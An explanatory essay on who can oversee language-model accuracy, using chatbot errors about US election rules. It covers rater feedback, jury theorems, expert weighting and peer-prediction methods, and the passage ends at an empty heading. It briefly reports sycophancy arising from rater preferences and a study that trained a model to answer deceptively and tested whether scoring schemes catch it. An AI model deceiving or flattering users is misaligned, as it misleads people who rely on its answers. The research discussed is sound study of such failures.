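# Stakeholder and community oversight of AI accuracy: who can judge whether models tell the truth, and how far it works

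## What it means to oversee a model's accuracy, and who can take part

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, answer questions on medicine, law and voting for millions of people, and some of their answers are false. The companies that build the models mostly decide what counts as an error and what to do about it. Participatory oversight is any arrangement that gives people outside the development team a part in setting standards, judging outputs, reporting errors or deciding consequences. It belongs to a wider movement for "participatory AI", which O'Neill's *Participatory AI* traces to fields as different as user-centred design and deliberation theory. The participants may be physicians, election officials, paid raters, volunteers or citizens picked by lot, and they differ widely in what they know and whom they can claim to represent.

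### One answer about a mail ballot

In June 2026, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit research organisation, asked six widely used models about US election rules. One question was whether a Pennsylvania voter would hear about a mistake on their mail ballot. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that every model wrongly answered, in English, Spanish or both, that a missing or incorrect date on the outer envelope was enough to invalidate the ballot. A federal appeals court had ruled ten months earlier that counties may not reject ballots for that reason (Votebeat, 2025).

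So the answer was incorrect. An answer can also mislead when nothing in it is false. The same study gives an example from Utah, where mail ballots have a field for a four-digit identification number. The number is technically required, but if it is missing, officials can use the voter's signature instead. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the requirement, and only four of those mentioned the signature option. A voter who read one of the other five could easily conclude that a ballot without the number would not be counted.

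Confidence is a separate issue. De la Fuente and colleagues describe a pattern of "false certainty", in which the models gave definitive answers about rules that were conditional or had recently changed, without hinting that the voter should check them.

Seven analysts checked the answers against a reference that the team had compiled from official election sites, and rated them as accurate and complete, incomplete, outdated, or verifiably inaccurate. *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by the US democracy organisation States United, justifies treating such sites as the authority on the grounds that the office that publishes a deadline also administers it, so changes appear there first. That is a good reason, but the sites' authority isn't final, because courts can change the rules they publish. Courts had ordered Pennsylvania to count mail ballots with date errors in more than half a dozen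 cases, and higher courts had always reinstated the date rule, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania must stop throwing out mail ballots over date errors, court rules*. An answer that was correct before the latest ruling, in August 2025, became wrong after it, and another ruling could make it correct again. In February 2026 both the Republican National Committee and the state asked the US Supreme Court to review the ruling, as Democracy Docket records.

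### Accuracy, truthfulness and honesty

Accuracy is a property of statements: they match the facts or they don't. Truthfulness is a property of the model, its disposition to avoid false or misleading statements, including misleading omissions and false confidence. Honesty concerns the fit between what a system asserts and what it believes, if it can believe anything. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, write the difference as two conditions on every statement S:

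$$\text{Truthful: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)) \qquad \text{Honest: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$

The first condition is much more practical for outsiders to check. An election official can compare a statement with the law, but nobody has a reliable way to tell what any given model believes. Evans and colleagues also worry that if training rewards a system both for honesty and for stating some useful falsehood, the easiest way to earn both rewards is to believe the falsehood.

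Their formula covers only what they call narrow truthfulness, the avoidance of false statements. The Utah answers meet that standard, as would a model that never says anything. Broad truthfulness also requires a system to be informative, to avoid misleading with true statements and to be open about the limits of its knowledge. This is closer to what voters need, and it is the sense used in the definition above. Evans and colleagues nonetheless prefer to base standards on the narrow sense, because a vague standard is hard to enforce fairly. Since no system can avoid every error, they propose to penalise "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false where a contemporary AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The Pennsylvania error looks negligent by that test, because the models had web search, the ruling was public, and at least three of the twelve answers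 to the question were not marked as containing outdated or inaccurate content.

### Why the errors sound so good

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces "hallucinations", or plausible false statements, to two stages of a model's production. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a large body of text. The model learns spelling and grammar well because they follow patterns. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not seen it often enough can only produce a plausible date. The paper proves that a model's error rate when generating statements is, roughly, at least twice its error rate when sorting valid statements from invalid ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong, even if the text contains no errors.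 Later training could in principle teach the model to admit ignorance. But most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

### How raters' judgments become model behaviour

Human feedback training, one of those later stages, is the place where outsiders' opinions enter a model most directly. In its standard form it goes like this:

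1. Developers collect prompts and have the model produce two or more answers to each.
2. Human raters compare the answers and mark the one they prefer, usually with written guidance on what to look for.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer $r$ to a prompt $c$ a score $R(r \mid c)$. The predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(R(A \mid c)-R(B \mid c))})$, so a lead of two points means that A should win about 88% of the time.
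4. Developers adjust the original model so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began.

A common variant skips the reward model and adjusts the original model on the comparisons themselves.

This procedure rewards truth only so far as raters recognise and prefer it. Suppose one answer flatly tells a voter that an undated ballot is void, and another explains that the rule is in litigation and suggests calling the county. A rater with a few minutes and no knowledge of Pennsylvania law may well choose the first, and training then extends that preference to similar questions. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), reward models inherit raters' preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in its survey of causes that raters also favour answers that agree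 with them, which pushes models towards sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of truth.

Kalai and colleagues cite work in which human feedback methods reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, so it would be wrong to conclude that human feedback makes models less accurate overall. Many raters presumably know the right answer on those subjects or can find it quickly. Problems arise on subjects where raters can't do either.

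### Who could take part, and what they might know

A domain expert has recognised knowledge of the subject that a model is answering about, and often notices details that nobody else would. For example, Arizona voters whose signature doesn't match the one on file have until five calendar days after the 2026 elections to fix the mismatch. Five of the six models in the study by de la Fuente and colleagues answered five business days, which was the old rule. The two answers look equally plausible to a general reader. An ethicist contributes reasoned judgments that are harder to check, such as when an omission amounts to deception, or how much risk of error a developer may impose on someone who has no other source of advice.

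End users, the people who use the deployed system for their own purposes, know what they were trying to do and what happened afterwards. They also meet the system in conditions that its developers may never have tried. In the same study 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, against 55% of Spanish ones, and a team that tests mostly in English would have little occasion to find out. Lay raters, who judge outputs without specialist knowledge of the subject, can tell a developer how an ordinary reader will understand an answer, though not, in general, whether it is true. Volunteer communities have numbers, persistence and a spread of languages and local sources that no company would pay for. As for the wider public, its members are the only authority on what they themselves expect from a machine that answers questions, and which kinds of error they would least forgive. (Which of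 these forms of knowledge deserve the name of expertise is a question with a theory of its own.)

### Four points of involvement

Outsiders can help set the standard for accuracy, judge the model's outputs, report errors, or decide what to do about them.

The standard determines what the later stages can find. Three studies of election answers from 2026 reported very different error rates. States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search answers early in the year and found no verifiable factual errors. De la Fuente and colleagues classed 12% of English answers as outdated or inaccurate. Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The studies differed in their questions, products and dates, so these figures don't contradict one another, but the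 definition of an error can change the result even within a single study. De la Fuente and colleagues' figure rises from 12% to 29% when they add incomplete answers. States United found no factual errors, but 88.9% of ChatGPT's answers about races for governor gave incomplete lists of candidates. Developers write their own standards into behaviour specifications, the published documents on how their models should behave, and anyone with a say in those documents influences every later verdict.

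Judging outputs is the most familiar role. Analysts can check answers against a key, as above, or specialists can vote on them. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) describes a January 2024 test in which state and local election officials and other testers rated answers from the models of the day. Half of the answers were judged inaccurate by a majority.

Almost anyone can report errors. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election officials to periodically ask chatbots questions that voters are likely to ask, log the mistakes and report them through the developers' feedback channels. The developers decide whether to act on these reports. In 2024, a group of secretaries of state, who are the chief election officials in most US states, flagged false election information from the chatbot Grok. The company did not correct it immediately, and its response amounted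 to a shrug, according to Minnesota's Steve Simon in the Taipei Times (2024). Google did act after an investigation found that its search summaries gave normal ranges for liver tests without regard to age, sex or ethnicity. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the company removed the summaries only for the particular phrases that the investigation had flagged.

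### Arnstein's ladder

The standard tool for describing such differences in power comes from American city planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) defines participation as the redistribution of power and arranges its forms on eight rungs. Arnstein had seen many committees that changed nothing, and had been an adviser on citizen participation in the federal Model Cities programme.

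Arnstein counted the lowest two rungs, manipulation and therapy, as non-participation, because their purpose is to "educate" or "cure" the participants. She grouped the next three as tokenism. Informing and consultation let people hear and be heard, with no assurance that anyone will heed them, and placation lets them advise while officials keep the right to decide. Real power begins with partnership, where citizens can negotiate, and increases through delegated power, where they hold most of the seats, to citizen control.

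Arnstein acknowledged that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc, and that a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs. She also acknowledged that hers leaves out the obstacles to climbing it, such as gaps in the community's own knowledge and the difficulty of organising a representative and accountable group.

Most of the designs in the table are low on the ladder. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle* cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects that similarly found mostly consultation.

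| Design | Participants | Point of involvement | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist audit | Domain experts, often with trained analysts | Judging outputs; sometimes setting the standard | Can publish findings; the developer may ignore them unless a contract or law says otherwise |
| User rating | End users | Judging outputs, reporting errors | The developer decides what weight the ratings carry |
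| Volunteer fact-check | Unpaid contributors | Judging outputs | From suggestions up to control over what other users see, within the platform's rules |
| Citizens' panel | People chosen to resemble a population, with expert briefings | Setting the standard | Recommendations |
| Advisory council | Appointed experts, ethicists or group representatives | Setting the standard; sometimes consequences | Advice to whoever appointed it |
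| Statutory body | Officials with a legal mandate | Setting the standard, deciding consequences | Binding orders or penalties within its remit |

Even a prominent public consultation can give participants little influence over the outcome. In the French Citizens' Convention on Climate, 150 people chosen by lot produced 149 proposals over several months. The president promised to pass them on "without a filter", but the law that followed weakened several of the main ones (Ter-Minassian, 2025, *Democratizing AI Governance*).

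### More accurate models or more legitimate decisions

People who call for participation tend to have two goals, either of which can be achieved without the other. They want models to make fewer errors, and they want decisions about models to be legitimate, so that the people affected have reason to accept how those decisions were made.

Arnstein gives an example of each. In Denver, planners wrongly assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers were overcharging them. The residents explained that those shopkeepers also gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque, and together they and the planners changed the plan to one for credit institutions. In New Haven, officials held a meeting of several hundred residents about a grant proposal that the residents had not helped to draft, and asked for a show of hands on whether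 they favoured a health clinic. The residents' complaint was about who had decided, though the clinic itself may have been an excellent idea.

Voting cannot determine whether a claim is accurate. Ter-Minassian presents Klein's argument in *Le goût du vrai* that scientific truth comes from empirical testing, not consensus. For example, a referendum on envelope dates would not have told a Pennsylvania voter what the court had ruled. As a counterpoint, Ter-Minassian cites experiments by Arras and Braun in which inclusive consultation made regulation more legitimate. That is a benefit, but it does not show that the regulation was better informed.

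Some decisions about truthfulness have no correct answer for an expert to find. Around 2 February 2026, Google's search began answering many election questions with a list of links instead of a written summary. States United found that the summaries had mentioned an official state site 55.6% of the time. The lists came with no guidance, but a list of links can't misstate a deadline. Whether voters are better off with the list depends on how they weigh a missing explanation against a wrong one, so they have a claim to be heard even if they don't know election law.

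Few people have both the knowledge to judge an answer and a mandate from the people who use the model. A panel that mirrors the population may not know whether a deadline is five business days or five calendar days, and the official who does know has no mandate from a chatbot's users. Evans and colleagues propose formal bodies to rule on disputed AI statements and certify systems as truthful, but warn that political interests could capture these bodies and use them for censorship or propaganda. They also advise against tying the bodies closely to precedent. For example, an arbiter that ruled on Pennsylvania's envelope dates before August 2025 and held to that ruling would have marked correct answers as false in the following months.

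## Theory: when a group of judges finds the truth

Most oversight schemes collect verdicts from several people and combine them, usually by majority vote or averaging. The result can be good evidence about whether a claim is true if the voters know something about it. How good depends on how often each voter is right and whether voters tend to make the same mistakes. The mathematics dates to the work of the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, in 1785.

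### Condorcet's jury theorem

Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether a Pennsylvania county may reject a mail ballot for a missing envelope date. Condorcet assumed that one answer is correct whatever the group decides, and that every judge has the same probability $p$ of picking it. He also assumed that the judges are independent, so that learning that one of them is right doesn't change the odds that another is. For an odd number of judges $n$, the majority is then right with probability

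$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If $p$ is above one half, $P_n$ rises towards 1 as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the judges' verdicts to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. Over many tosses, the share of correct tosses settles near $p$, so if $p$ is above one half, the majority is almost sure to be correct.

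If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, larger groups do worse, with the majority right about 25% of the time in a group of 11 and about 2% in a group of 101.

Judges can do worse than a coin toss. A rater checking Arizona's deadline for fixing a ballot signature, for example, may find the old rule on most websites and pick the wrong answer. Training on human feedback has the same weakness. If most raters prefer the wrong answer to some kind of question, hiring more of them only makes the reward model more likely to learn that preference.

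### Errors that judges share

Judges who vote in secret and never talk to each other may still not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts or a shared method, make people right or wrong together even when nobody influences anybody. For example, two raters who have never met can be misled by the same outdated web page.

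Suppose that in 30% of cases all the judges follow one shared source, which is right 60% of the time, and that otherwise they judge independently. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall. With a very large group, the majority is always right in the independent cases and right 60% of the time in the others:

$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times 0.6=0.88$$

No number of extra judges can take the group past 88%.

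Shared error can also come from the questions themselves. Suppose the evidence is helpful on three quarters of questions, where each judge is right 70% of the time, and misleading on the rest, where each is right 30% of the time. The average is again 60%. But a large group's majority will be right on nearly all of the first kind and wrong on nearly all of the second, so its accuracy approaches 75% but goes no higher. This example illustrates a theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann: as a group grows, its majority becomes more reliable, but only up to a ceiling that is roughly the share of questions on which the evidence is helpful.

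| How the judges err | 1 judge | 11 judges | 101 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, each right 60% of the time | 60% | 75% | 98% | 100% |
| Independently, each right 40% of the time | 40% | 25% | 2% | 0% |
| All follow one source in 30% of cases | 60% | 71% | 87% | 88% |
| Evidence misleads them on a quarter of questions | 60% | 71% | 75% | 75% |

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* discusses a formula for how many independent experts a correlated group is worth when its members estimate a number, such as an accuracy score. If the errors of $J$ experts have an average correlation of $\rho$, the group is worth $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent experts. At a correlation of 0.2, a hundred experts are worth fewer than five independent ones.

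The remedy is to add evidence as well as people. A reviewer who phones the county election office contributes something that ten more readers of the same web page can't. Where judges do fall into groups with common sources, one can treat each group as a single voter and then combine the groups. (Bridging, which counts support only so far as it comes from people who usually disagree, has a similar motive.)

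### How much weight an expert should get

Condorcet's theorem assumes that all judges are equally accurate. When they aren't, adding people can make the majority less accurate. Three independent experts who are each right 90% of the time reach a correct majority about 97% of the time. If two lay raters who are each right 60% of the time join them and everyone gets one vote, the figure falls to 94%. With eight lay raters instead of two, it falls to 91%.

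Unequal votes fix this. If both answers start out equally likely, a vote from a judge with accuracy $p_i$ multiplies the odds of the answer that judge chose by $p_i/(1-p_i)$. Votes from independent judges multiply together, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. So the best rule gives each judge the weight

$$w_i=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and picks the answer with the larger total. Nitzan and Paroush (1982) published this result, as did Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*.

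In natural logarithms, an expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.20, and a lay judge who is right 60% of the time gets about 0.41. The expert therefore outweighs five lay judges who all disagree with the expert (combined weight 2.03), but not six (2.43). Against five, the odds in the expert's favour are only 9 to about 7.6, so the expert is right in about 54% of such disputes.

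The other members of a group don't affect a judge's weight, but they do affect how much influence that weight gives the judge. Shapley and Grofman give the example of two judges who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either strong judge alone, but the optimal weights raise this to 92.7%. With those weights, the two strong judges decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. In a group of three at 55%, 60% and 70%, the best rule is to follow the 70% judge and ignore the others. A judge who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so the vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

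### Why the weights are hard to know

Measuring a judge's accuracy takes questions with known answers, which the questions that judges are needed for don't have. A developer can mix in test questions that it has already settled, but these must resemble the open questions, and it takes a lot of them. A judge who gets 60 out of 100 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 50% to 70%, so the log-odds weight for their vote could be anywhere from 0 to 0.85.

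The obvious proxies for a judge's competence are flawed. Scoring judges by how often they agree with the majority penalises those who know something the majority doesn't, such as an official who has read last week's ruling. Credentials are easier to check, but a general credential may be weak evidence of competence on the question at hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that any proxy for competence might mislead, and that excluding citizens without a university education, for instance, could lower a group's competence.

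Rough weights can be good enough. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) studies panels in which a fallible chair sets the weights. In its example, five experts have accuracies of 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90%. A simple majority is right 82% of the time, and the optimal rule, following the best expert, is right 90% of the time. A chair who is right only 60% of the time, and who estimates each expert's accuracy by how often the two of them would agree, sets weights that are far too small and too even. The panel is still right 89.8% of the time because the chair has ranked the experts correctly. This depends on the chair being better than chance and on errors being independent. If the chair and the weaker experts had all learned the same outdated rule, the chair would mistake their agreement for competence. In the paper's simulations with unknown accuracies, a second chair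 rarely helped, and some panels did better with no chair.

### Does diversity beat ability?

When judges' votes are weighted optimally, more able judges get more weight. But Hong and Page (2004) argued in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that picking the best individuals can be a mistake when a team has to search for a solution.

Hong and Page simulated a search for the highest value among 2,000 positions in a ring, each with a random value. A problem solver was an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, which allows 6,840 solvers. Each solver tried its steps in turn, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps helped. In a team, another member then carried on from that position. A team of ten solvers picked at random did better than a team of the ten best. Hong and Page's explanation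 was that the best solvers resemble one another and so get stuck in the same places.

They also published a theorem, which drew the fiercest criticism. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), Thompson pointed out that the theorem's assumptions nearly contain its conclusion. It assumes that every solver sometimes fails alone, but that from any position short of the best, some solver can make progress. So a team that includes every solver always succeeds, while a team of copies of the best solver sometimes fails. The proof gets these two teams by drawing repeatedly from a small pool of solvers. With six solvers, fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six, while the best fifty out of 10,000 draws will all be copies of the top one. This has little to do with hiring, because people can't be copied. Thompson also showed by counterexample that the theorem as printed fails when two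 positions can have the same value.

Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but attributed it to randomness. Teams of ten that she chose for maximum diversity, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median of 200 random teams. This objection seems to me weaker than the one to the theorem, since a team chosen only for variety may include many poor solvers.

Variety could still help a team whose members are all reasonably good.

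Later work has not settled whether diversity beats ability in general. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when. According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, random groups tend to be more varied than expert ones when a problem has many solutions that are only locally best and many possible ways to search. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier studies found diversity more important for estimating quantities and ability more important for hard technical problems.

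In the simulation, every solver can see which of two positions is better. This is sometimes true when people check AI answers for errors. Once a reviewer with unusual habits finds the court ruling, the other reviewers can read it and agree. The simulation provides no support for using diverse panels to vote on claims that nobody present can verify, or for choosing a panel to mirror the population. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explains that the study concerned differences in how people approach problems, not necessarily differences of race, gender or age.

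### Asking judges to predict each other

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a way to find a knowledgeable minority without an answer key. In their "surprisingly popular" method, each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method selects the answer that is more common than people predicted.

Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. The capital is Harrisburg. People who know this also tend to know that others get it wrong, so both groups expect many people to say yes.

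An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would say yes if it weren't, and starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely. By Bayes' rule, people whose information points to yes should predict 78% yes answers, and people whose information points to no should predict 66%. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so 60% say yes. The average prediction is about 73%, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer even though it lost the vote. Anyone unsure which possibility is true will predict between 60% and 90% yes answers, and so will overestimate the share who give the wrong answer.

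The envelope-date question has the same structure, since a voter who has read about the August 2025 ruling probably realises that most people haven't. But the method works only if some people are informed and others have sensible expectations. A conspiracy theory would also be surprisingly popular if the small group that believes it were slightly larger than everyone expects.

Peer prediction uses a similar idea to reward honest answers. The principle is that an honest, informative answer helps to predict what other informed people will answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A small model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer $A_t$ is, then estimates again after seeing another model's answer $A_s$. The second model's score is

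$$\log \Pr(A_t\mid A_s)-\log \Pr(A_t)$$

If seeing $A_s$ raises the estimate from 20% to 40%, the score is about 0.69. If it lowers the estimate to 10%, the score is about −0.69. The models take turns in each role, and the procedure uses no answer key. When all participants share the same prior beliefs, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by deviating alone. No other equilibrium gives higher scores.

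Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on about 37,000 questions from 85 domains. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using a much larger model as an ordinary judge worked less well.

The correlation between a model's average score and its actual accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where many of the public's questions would fall. In one test with four participants, the scores favoured deception once half or more of them were deceptive, though with a smaller expert the scores sometimes still favoured honesty. No choice of expert corrects errors that all the models share, because the method rewards them for reporting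 what they believe. If they all absorbed the same outdated election rule, their honest answers will be wrong but will predict one another very well.

### What a judging scheme needs

Jury theorems apply only to questions with a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. "Does this reply give the current deadline?" has such an answer, but "Which reply do you prefer?" does not, at least where accuracy is concerned. The options offered also matter, because judges often fail to recognise a very specific truth when the only alternative is "something else". With several specific options, the most popular answer in a large group of independent judges still tends to be correct, provided that each judge is more likely to pick the correct answer than any particular wrong one. Suppose the correct deadline for Arizona is five calendar days, and 40% of judges would choose it, 35% would choose five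 business days and the rest would choose something else. The most popular answer in a large enough group will be correct, even though most of the judges will choose a wrong one.

The people running a scheme also need to know where its judges do worse than chance. Judges who average 60% accuracy can still be wrong more often than right on some kinds of question, such as those about recently changed rules, and adding votes on those questions makes the result worse. The organizers should therefore test judges on each subject separately and include questions about recent changes. Where lay raters are right less than half the time, the organizers should send the question to someone who knows the subject or look for new evidence.

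Discussion among judges is harder to assess. Judges share their sources, which usually makes each of them better informed but also makes their errors more alike. Discussion can also spread a bad source or the opinion of a confident leader. A developer could see which of these happened by recording each judge's verdict and sources before and after the discussion.

Finally, giving some judges more weight than others needs a justification that those with less weight could accept. The philosopher David Estlund grants that some citizens are more competent than others, but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so people excluded from a decision could rightfully object to being ruled by the others. This objection is weak when an election official outvotes lay raters on a filing deadline, but much stronger when experts decide how cautious a chatbot should be with everyone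 else.

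## Theory: who counts as an expert and who can speak for others

To give experts extra weight, somebody has to decide who the experts are, and that person may know very little about the subject. Suppose a product manager at an AI company wants a chatbot to answer questions about Pennsylvania's mail ballots. One election lawyer tells her that counties must now count undated ballots, and another says they need not. She has no legal training, so what grounds could she have for believing one over the other? Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/expert problem and traces it to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

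### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do, and the skill to apply them to new questions. People can have a reputation for expertise without the knowledge. *What Do Experts Know* objects that a single chemistry course doesn't make an undergraduate an expert in chemistry, even though most people know less. Goldman's definition does also require a substantial body of true beliefs, but he admits that this threshold is very vague. He considers five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to judge experts.

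The manager could listen to the lawyers argue. Much of what they say will be "esoteric", meaning she can't check it herself, but she can still notice whether one lawyer answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of who knows more. He is warier of speed and smoothness, because a well-coached witness can have both without knowing much.

She could also ask more lawyers and count heads. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show when another opinion adds anything. Let $H$ be the claim that undated ballots count, and let $X$ and $Y$ be the facts that two lawyers believe it. Together, their opinions multiply the odds of $H$ by

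$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\neg H)}$$

If each lawyer would believe the claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the first lawyer's belief multiplies the odds that it is true by four, which turns an even chance into 80%. A second, independent lawyer who also believes it multiplies the odds by four again, for about 94%. But if the second lawyer believes whatever the first one does, his opinion leaves the odds unchanged and the chance stays at 80%. The same is true if he follows her only 40% of the time, as long as he is as likely to follow her when she is wrong as when she is right. His agreement counts only if he had some chance of catching her mistake, either because he researched the question separately or because he tested her reasoning and could have rejected it.

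Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners accept. So if a whole profession is mistaken, it will certify people who share the mistake. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found plenty of credentials among mental health professionals but much less evidence of expertise.

Another clue is who funds an expert's work. In a study Goldman cites, 38% of non-profit-funded reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. That is a good reason to ask who funded an audit of a chatbot. But often both experts have something to gain, and a novice will struggle to detect a bias that runs through an entire field.

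Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether there is one. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something the rest of us don't, particularly where a lucky guess is unlikely. Experts who have proved themselves this way can vouch for others, including the people they train. But novices seldom have these records. A juror, for example, can't investigate an expert witness's history.

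An AI company is better placed than a juror to judge experts, because it can record what its reviewers say about unsettled questions, wait for a court or an agency to settle them, and then score the reviewers. This won't help with questions that nobody settles in public.

Some philosophers are less hopeful. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and earlier evidence that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than novices'. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on an expert's forecast. It matters less when a county official corrects a ballot deadline, because the official only needs to have read the current rule. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that novices have little hope of settling an expert dispute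 by judging the issue themselves, but proposes abandoning the problem.

### Experts without certificates

Credentials also miss people who learned a subject by living with it. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, argue that sociologists had made a good case for including such people in technical decisions but had not explained how far to extend participation. They first distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough only to discuss the field competently with people who do that work.

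Art critics, for example, have interactional expertise in painting. Collins and Evans suggest that critics may be the best judges of art, since artists make it for people to experience, whereas practitioners may be the better judges of science. A chatbot's answer about voting resembles both, because readers can judge whether they understood it, but only someone who knows election law can judge whether what they understood is true.

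Collins and Evans reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms. They prefer "experience-based experts", and insist that these experts belong to small specialist groups and aren't spread through the population. They also count scientists as ordinary citizens outside their own specialism. Scientists one step removed from a dispute are often more certain about it than the specialists, because they get a simplified account of it. If the same is true in medicine, a company that asks a dermatologist to check a chatbot's answers on heart drugs may get more confident but less accurate verdicts than a cardiologist would give.

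Collins and Evans think specialists should have the last word on truth within their specialism, but they don't claim to prove it. They write that "this is the kind of society we like". In a later summary, they present the theory as a defence against both excessive reliance on science and unrestrained suspicion of experts.

### Sheep farmers and AIDS activists

The standard example of experience-based expertise comes from the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. In May 1986, rain brought down radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident. The British government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep in June. Its scientists expected the problem to pass within weeks, but the last restrictions in Britain ended only in 2012. The scientists had relied on what was known about clay soils, which bind caesium. In the acid, peaty soils of the hills, plants could still absorb it, so the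 sheep kept eating it.

The British sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and described the case in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). Officials advised farmers to keep their sheep on the less contaminated valley grass. The farmers knew that this grass was scarce and that they would need it later in the year. Scientists also spread a clay mineral on the hills to bind the caesium, and tested its effect on sheep in fenced plots. Farmers warned that hill sheep were used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would spoil the comparison. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason.

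The farmers knew far more than the scientists about sheep and hill farming, but they couldn't have learned from experience how caesium behaves in peat. Many of them suspected that some of the contamination came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site and was older than Chernobyl. Scientists at first dismissed this, then conceded that about half of the caesium had come from other sources, including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at the site. The farmers had good reason to be suspicious, but it took measurements to show how far they were right. A scheme that recruits people for their local knowledge should therefore ask them about things they have dealt with.

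In Cumbria, hardly anyone could translate between the two groups. In the United States, AIDS activists learned to do it themselves. *Impure Science* (1996), by the American sociologist Steven Epstein, describes how they taught themselves virology, statistics and the design of drug trials in the late 1980s. They already knew that participants broke trial rules, which many researchers had overlooked. Trials often barred participants from taking other medicines, but people with a fatal disease took them anyway, and some had their pills analysed to find out whether they were on the placebo. This made the data much less clean than the protocols suggested. The activists argued for trials that admitted a wider range of patients and let them take other treatments. Some leading statisticians agreed, and activists gained seats on the committees of the federal trials network.

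The activists couldn't tell whether a drug worked just from knowing how patients behave in a trial, and they came to disagree about how much evidence to demand. In 1994 one group of treatment activists urged regulators not to approve the drug saquinavir quickly on limited data, while others protested that dying people should have access to it. Epstein also describes a growing distance between the activists who had mastered the science, many of them white, well-educated gay men, and other members of the movement. As these activists became better able to talk to researchers, it became less clear whom they represented.

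### Resembling people and acting for them

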